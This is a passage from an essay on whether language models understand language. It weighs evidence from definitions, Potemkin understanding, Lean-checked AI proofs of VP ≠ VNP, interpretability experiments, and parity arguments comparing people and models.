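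If an imitator had only a 0.05 probability of giving the answer, the ratio would be 18 and the odds would be 18 to 4, a probability of 82 per cent. A system that understands is no more likely to give this answer than the other answer, so the whole difference comes from how hard the answer is to fake.

More answers of the easy kind don't help much, because an imitator that has absorbed one website about boilers has probably absorbed the rest.

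The mimicry argument and the gaming problem both give us reason to think an imitator is more likely to produce a given text, but mainly when the text is something people often write or answers a question examiners often ask. Block's machine, by contrast, would give a sensible answer to everything, so no text could be evidence against it. We dismiss it only because it would be too big to fit in the universe.

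The starting probability matters too. If the man had started at 1 per cent, the harder answer would have raised it only to 15 per cent. Searle thought that running a program could never be enough for understanding, so no answer would have changed his mind. Two people can therefore agree about everything a chatbot has written and still disagree about whether it understands.

### Definitions that don't help

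To find out which it is, the man should ask something that an imitator would probably get wrong. He could write that he has unscrewed the pressure gauge and that it still shows half a bar on the kitchen table. Most advice about low readings is to add water, but anyone who knows what a gauge does will tell him that this one is broken.

(A current chatbot would probably get this right. The bat and the ball, or Ullman's transparent bag of popcorn, were good questions of this kind until they became famous.)

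A definition is a much worse test, at least for a language model. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that definitions work fairly well for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly, so a correct definition rules that mistake out. But a model may make mistakes that no person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a "potemkin" when a model passes a test that people could pass only if they understood the concept, and then misapplies the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

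For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to write lines in this scheme, it used a word that didn't rhyme. It then acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme when asked about the result.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still got about 27 per cent of the questions wrong when it had to say whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. It also failed 40 per cent of the time when it had to produce an example, and equally often when it had to edit one. (The paper reports the first figure as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.)

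The study didn't give the same questions to people, which is a serious gap. Some of the psychology questions asked whether, according to experts, a real Reddit post showed a particular bias. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with the experts about some of the posts.

In a second experiment, which didn't depend on such labels, the models produced examples or non-examples of a concept, then judged their own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. In a related test, Claude 3.5 correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. But OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2 per cent of the time, so the fault varies between models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones.

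A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding because an imitator is very likely to produce one. Applying the concept is better evidence, and most of these models could do it more often than not. They seem to have had part of the ability we expect of a person who can give the definition.

### Proofs that nobody had written

An imitator should find it hardest to produce something correct, difficult and not already in any text, such as a new mathematical proof. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain calculations are. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains it in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

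A square grid of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For larger square grids, both are sums of all the products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20 by 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs allow a lot of cancelling. In the 1970s, nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Leslie Valiant asked whether one could exist.

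The answer is no, at least for methods that use only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof establishes that for an n by n grid, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c greater than 0

A fast method would need at most some fixed power of n, such as n³, which equals 2^(3 × log n). No fixed power is enough, because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

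Mathematicians can be fooled by a proof that sounds right, but here a program called Lean has checked every step. Lean also requires details that experts leave out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes an argument that needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. On paper, people ignore the small values of n for which this fails. If k is 3, for instance, it is true for n = 10 (1000/1024) but false for n = 9 (729/512), so Lean requires a separate argument for the small cases. Style doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, whereas a missing full stop could persuade interrogators in the Turing test that they were talking to a person.

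A typical speaker in the field wouldn't have produced this proof either. One well-known research programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry, but according to Fortnow's post, Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The same week, OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying grids of numbers could beat the one it had published in October. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had thought about whether anyone would improve on that method, but he admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that someone would prove this impossible.

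AI fails at most such problems. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October, its system had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. These failures are only weak evidence that the system lacks understanding. People who understood the permanent well had failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for over forty years, so a system that understands would probably fail too. Suppose a system that understands had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding and one that only imitates had a 1 in 100,000 chance. Success would then multiply the odds that the system understands by a thousand, raising a probability of 20 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

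The system would be very unlikely to find a long proof by trying moves at random and letting Lean reject the failures. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten valid moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to proceed, and Lean can only confirm that a move is allowed, not that it brings the proof closer to completion. The system has to pick out the promising moves, and if a human mathematician did that, we would call it understanding the problem.

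The proofs are therefore very strong evidence of two kinds of understanding, at least in mathematics: knowing what follows from a statement, and using concepts correctly in new cases. They may also show that the system's words are about the right things, because knowing what a permanent is probably takes little more than knowing how it relates to other mathematical objects, though that wouldn't be true of a beech. The proofs give us almost no evidence about whether the system was trying to communicate, and none about whether it was conscious of what the symbols meant.

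Lean doesn't test every kind of understanding. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," he writes. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he helped write a different proof of it.

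An examiner could ask the system that proved VP ≠ VNP a similar question. Since the determinant does have a shortcut, any correct proof about the permanent has to fail if you put the minus signs back. A system that understood its proof in the way Fortnow's advisor wanted should be able to say where it would fail and why. Because the proof was new, the system couldn't have learned the answer from other people's explanations of it.

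Fortnow still doubts that AI will settle P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says solving it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also recalls that in 2022 he thought it was a distant dream for AI just to fill in the details of his proofs.

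### Looking inside

Sometimes no text can show which of two explanations is right. Imagine two programs that add two-digit numbers. One looks up the answer in a table of all 8,100 sums, and the other adds the digits and carries the one. They always give the same answers, so you can't tell from the answers which program is which. If the programs also accept longer numbers, you can test them with 347 + 285, which isn't in the table. Otherwise, you have to examine their code.

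A language model's method is harder to read from its numbers, but researchers can change part of its internal state and see what happens to the answer. If one part seems to hold the carried one, removing it should make the answer too small by ten, whereas a lookup table has no part that holds a carried one. The experiments on what Noor believes about her oat milk worked in much the same way and could distinguish a lookup from other methods even when the model's answers were all correct.

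This is the direct evidence that Schwitzgebel and Pober ask for when something might be a mimic, but it is more useful for ruling out a bad method than for showing that a good one amounts to understanding. Block imagines Martians who talk and behave as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He thinks his own machine lacks a certain "richness" in how it processes information, but admits he can't say much about what it is.

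*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) mentions that investigators might find mechanisms behind an AI's mimicry that do the same job as those in a human brain. Such a finding would impress anyone who thinks that understanding depends on how a system is organised, but not Searle, who thought that the biology mattered.

Block describes another machine, which calculates the path of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. He says that when it types your philosophical remarks, it is only computing paths and isn't doing philosophy. But someone who looked at your brain at the level of particles would see only moving particles too. Likewise, a language model only multiplies and adds numbers, but that would be true whether or not it understood boilers, so we can't tell from this whether it does.

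Researchers could investigate potemkins by looking inside the model. They could find the part of its state that controls how it defines a slant rhyme, change it so that the model gives a different definition, and then ask the model which pairs of words are slant rhymes. If its judgements changed to match the new definition, the model would be using one concept for both tasks. If they stayed the same, it would have learned the definition separately, like a child who can recite the numbers but can't hand over three fish.

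## If people are imitators too

When Sam Altman tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", he left it to his readers to decide whether this was an insult to people or a compliment to language models. The most defensible way to turn the tweet into an argument is the parity argument:

1. People talk largely by imitating others or by predicting what comes next.
2. People understand what they say.
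3. So talking in this way doesn't exclude understanding.

The argument is valid as long as both premises are about the same remarks. If people imitated only in small talk and understood only what they said about their jobs, the conclusion wouldn't follow. But one remark that is both imitated and understood is enough, such as a customer's "just looking, thanks" to a shop assistant who offers help. The argument therefore doesn't need the word "largely", and it doesn't depend on how much of adult speech consists of set phrases.

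### What the argument leaves out

The parity argument removes one reason for saying that language models can't understand, but it doesn't show that they do. Similarly, many good cooks learned from recipe books, so learning that way doesn't stop anyone from becoming a good cook, but that doesn't mean everyone who owns recipe books can cook. If the man with the boiler had ruled out understanding because chatbots "just predict words", he should now consider it possible, though the chatbot's messages are no better as evidence of it than they were before.

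A critic can also say that models *only* predict text, while people do other things too. The customer, for instance, wants the shop assistant to leave her alone. So the fact that people understand doesn't show that a system that only predicts can understand.

The parity argument supports the conclusion that models understand only with a further premise, that models share whatever makes people understand the words they borrow. The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* gives reasons not to infer this premise from how well models predict people. A programmer can work out in her head what a short program will print, but she doesn't do it the way a computer chip does. The post also asks whether a language model that aliens trained on their own internet would think more like the aliens or more like our language models. If it would think more like our models, then how a model works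 depends less on who wrote the text than on the network and its training. A commenter replied with a long list of studies that found similarities between language models and brains. The post's author answered that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thinking as a whole.

But models may not need to work as people do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean assuming that a model lacks an ability if its method differs from ours. A network that had learned a general method of addition could still add, even if no person uses that method. On this view, the further premise is that models' abilities are general enough, and researchers have to test this one ability at a time.

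### Evolution, prediction and carrying the one

The best recent version of the parity argument comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). He was responding to a discussion of The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, in which Kelsey Piper explained that developers also train chatbots to follow instructions. Commenters had objected that this just adds layers to a machine that basically predicts the next token. Alexander thinks they confuse several levels, on each of which people and models are alike:

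| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the system | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies, for profit |
| How it learns | By predicting what the senses will report next | By predicting the next token |
| How it thinks | With a model of the world, and steps such as carrying the one | Probably much the same |
| What happens underneath | Strange patterns of activity in brain cells | Strange patterns of activity in the network |

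The process that shaped a system can explain it without describing what happens inside it. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring people who reproduced, yet someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use that same brain to choose celibacy. Likewise, Alexander argues, prediction shaped the network, but the network needn't contain anything like the thought "which word usually comes next?"

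His example comes from Anthropic, where Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026). Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the word has to go on the next line. If the element were tin, the word would fit. A person can see how much room is left, but the network receives only a series of numbers representing tokens.

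The network solves the problem by adding up the lengths of the tokens. It represents this count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. It then rotates the curve to compare it with a similar curve for the line width, which gives the number of characters left, and checks whether the next word will fit. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the count, the network's predictions of where the line would break also changed. Deleting the count made its predictions worse, mainly at line breaks.

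A network that predicts a line break is literally predicting the next token, but that description leaves out the counting it does to make the prediction. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a similar point with two imaginary models, one for baseball and one for baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. They also think that post-training can change what a model is for, just as Play-Doh went from wallpaper cleaner to toy once the manufacturer added colours and moulds. They don't claim that models understand meaning, which they treat as a separate question.

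The second row of the table is the least secure. Alexander relies on the predictive coding theory of the brain. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) write that the view that perception is inference now dominates neuroscience, though Friston is one of its leading advocates. They add that the brain actively samples the world. A person who is unsure what she saw can look again, whereas a network in pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

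Experiments on predictive coding have produced conflicting results. Suppose an animal repeatedly sees the sequence A, A, A, B and comes to expect the B, then sees A, A, A, A. The last A should produce a strong response if brain cells signal prediction errors, but a weak one if they merely respond less to anything that repeats, which neuroscientists call adaptation. Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used a visual task of this kind in *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex* and concluded in favor of adaptation. The review *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* finds differences between species and between senses, and proposes new experiments to resolve them.

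People and models also differ in how they predict words. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), language models now predict the next word much better than people do, and their predictions are becoming less like people's. One reason is that a model can recall the exact words of a passage many pages back.

The comparison with evolution shows that a training goal doesn't determine how a system thinks, however brains learn, so Alexander doesn't need the second row to make that point. For the third row, he needs evidence about the models themselves to show that they think much as people do. The line breaks are good evidence that one model counts characters, but it could count characters without knowing what aluminium is.

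### Meaning what one says

Emily Bender rejects the comparison because borrowed phrases mean something to people, who use them intending to communicate. In her interview with WHYY, she distinguishes the conventional meaning of words, which a community shares, from what a speaker is trying to get across on a particular occasion. In her view, language models have access only to a shadow of conventional meaning, and they have that much because words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

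Bender also thinks that the comparison degrades people. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile, quotes her as saying that people want so badly to believe in the models' intelligence that they devalue themselves to match. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (Bender, 2024) reports that people often ask how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself, and that she has decided not to talk to anyone who won't take her humanity as given. That is a reasonable response to people who doubt that she understands anything. But the parity argument assumes that people understand, so someone who uses it already accepts that she does.

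The first part of her reply, that borrowed phrases are meaningful to people, restates a premise both sides share. If she also means that such phrases aren't meaningful to models, she is asserting what the other side denies, and she has to support it with the argument from form.

The second part, about intent, could identify a real difference in what causes the words. Someone who wants to leave a party says "I have an early start tomorrow". If she wanted to stay, she would say something else, even though the phrase would be just as common. If a model's words depended only on what people usually say, and never on anything it was trying to convey, its mechanism would differ from hers, and researchers could look for that difference.

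Bender (2024) herself applied the idea to machines in a conference talk. She thinks a calculator probably expresses its designers' intent to give accurate answers. For an old-fashioned flight-booking program, she lists the intents to find out the details of a trip and provide matching flights. For ELIZA, the early chatbot, she suggests an intent to produce engaging text, but calls it tenuous and too far removed from what the text means.

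The booking program asks "What day are you leaving?" because it doesn't have a date yet. A current chatbot that books flights may ask for the same reason, and we could check by giving it the date in advance and seeing whether it still asks. Some models also write requests for information they lack. GeneGPT, described in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), sends queries to genetics databases and uses the results. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44. GeneGPT still produces its queries by predicting one token at a time. Bender's reply therefore raises an important point, but it doesn't show that current models are more like ELIZA than like the booking program.

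### Millions of words and trillions

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 25 trillion words, which is around 250,000 times what a child has heard by that age. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* cites a 2023 estimate that models get ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children, but warns that counts of what children hear come from small samples.

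The same paper describes BabyBERTa, a small model trained on five million words of speech to children. It did well on some grammar rules, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, but much worse on others. It was also less accurate with the structure of questions than most two-year-olds.

A slow learner can still understand in the end, so learning from far more text than a child doesn't rule out understanding. But a good answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a child, because a model trained on 25 trillion words is more likely to have come across the answer already.

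Children and models also learn from different kinds of input. Children hear a speaker's tone of voice, see gestures and are with people who react to what they do. They also get little explicit correction, whereas developers train chatbots on people's ratings. In a public debate that Weil describes, Bender argued that children learn language in their relationships with caregivers. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, replied that children's learning is "self-supervised", like a model's. If we include everything a child sees and feels, her input may contain as much information as a model's training text, but nobody has measured it.

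The paper concludes that language models reveal little about how people learn language, and compares studying them to studying a hot air balloon to learn how birds fly. That may be right, but a balloon does fly, though differently from a bird, and models may likewise understand language even if they learn it differently from people.

### Balls before the word "ball"

A child has probably handled several balls by the time she says "ball", while a model that learns only from text starts with the word. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models copy people's picture of the world and not the world itself, while people get theirs both from others and from dealing with things directly. A model could therefore miss things that people don't write down because everybody knows them.

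Adults learn much of what they know from other people's words too. Most people who know that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil have never been there. The difference between people and models is greatest for words like "hot" and "heavy", which people learn partly by touch, and it nearly disappears for abstract terms like the permanent of a grid of numbers.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. He suggested that language models might therefore have concepts too. Bender considers the comparison dehumanizing. The argument is also weak, because Keller could feel water running over her hand, and lacking sight and hearing is very different from lacking all senses.

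People also have needs. A hungry child says "I'm hungry" because he wants food, and he soon finds out whether he was understood. Weil writes that we assume speakers expect to live with the implications of their words. An engineer who gives bad advice about a boiler may have to come back to deal with the leak, while a chatbot loses nothing if its advice is bad. Such stakes give people a reason to communicate, so they are relevant to whether a speaker means to tell anyone anything. They are less relevant to whether she knows what follows from her words, since a retired engineer who no longer cares about boilers still understands them.

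### Reasoning from one's own case

When someone says her tooth hurts, her friend believes her partly because he has said the same thing when his own tooth hurt. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill defended this reasoning, arguing that other people probably have feelings like his because they have bodies like his and behave as he does. The usual objection is that this generalises from a single case. But people have very similar brains and learn to talk in similar ways, so what is true of one person in such a basic matter is likely to be true of the rest. A chatbot has only the words in common with us, and it got them by learning to continue our text.

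We can therefore judge the same message differently, depending on who sent it, without being unfair. Suppose the man with the boiler knows that his helpline uses either an engineer or a chatbot. He gives odds of 9 to 1 that an engineer understands boilers and 1 to 4 that a chatbot does. Getting the easy advice about the expansion vessel multiplies the odds by 1.5 in either case. He should then be 93 per cent confident that the engineer understands boilers, or 27 per cent confident that the chatbot does, although he applied the same rule to both.

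His background knowledge also affects how much each answer proves. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists' tests rely on assumptions about how people typically work, which may not hold for language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's output can look knowledgeable or reasoned even when the mechanism behind it doesn't justify interpreting it as we would a person's words.

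Shared biology matters more for some kinds of understanding than for others. We can test whether a stranger understands boilers by asking him about them, so we don't infer it from his having a human brain. But no question will show whether he is conscious of what his words mean, so for that we rely mostly on his being like us. A chatbot's lack of shared biology is therefore a serious problem for the claim that it is conscious, but a much smaller one for the claim that it can reason about boilers, because good answers to enough hard questions can support that claim even if it seemed unlikely at first.

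It is unfair to require more of models than people can manage. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Millière and Rathkopf give an example of an unequal test. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did at least as well as the people.

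A test's format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions models with only pretraining that can't answer a false-belief question in the required form. They may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

### How a zip works

Some people use the comparison the other way round, arguing that if people often talk fluently about things they don't understand, fluent talk is poor evidence of understanding in a language model too. Hanson and Constantin suspected something like this from essays and job interviews, and psychologists have tested it more carefully.

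Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of several of them and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. The effect was much weaker or absent when people rated how well they knew the plots of films or how to do something such as bake biscuits. One reason may be that people can often work out how a device works while looking at it, and mistake this for already knowing how it works.

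Rebecca Lawson (2006) tested people's knowledge of bicycles by having them draw the missing parts of one or pick out the correct picture. Many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer. Even some regular cyclists made mistakes.

Most of these people could have talked fluently about bicycles without revealing that they couldn't explain how one works. So fluent talk is weak evidence that a speaker, human or chatbot, can explain how something works. But the experiments don't show that people fail to understand ordinary remarks. Someone who can't explain how a zip works still knows that it fastens her coat, that it can jam, and that she'll be cold if it breaks. She understands the word "zip" in most of the ways that matter in conversation, which is all the parity argument requires.

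Rozenblit and Keil's test also works less well on a language model, whose training text may include hundreds of explanations of how a zip works. A better test would be to ask the model what would happen if every second tooth on one side were missing. Unlike the model, a person who didn't know could look at the zip on her coat.
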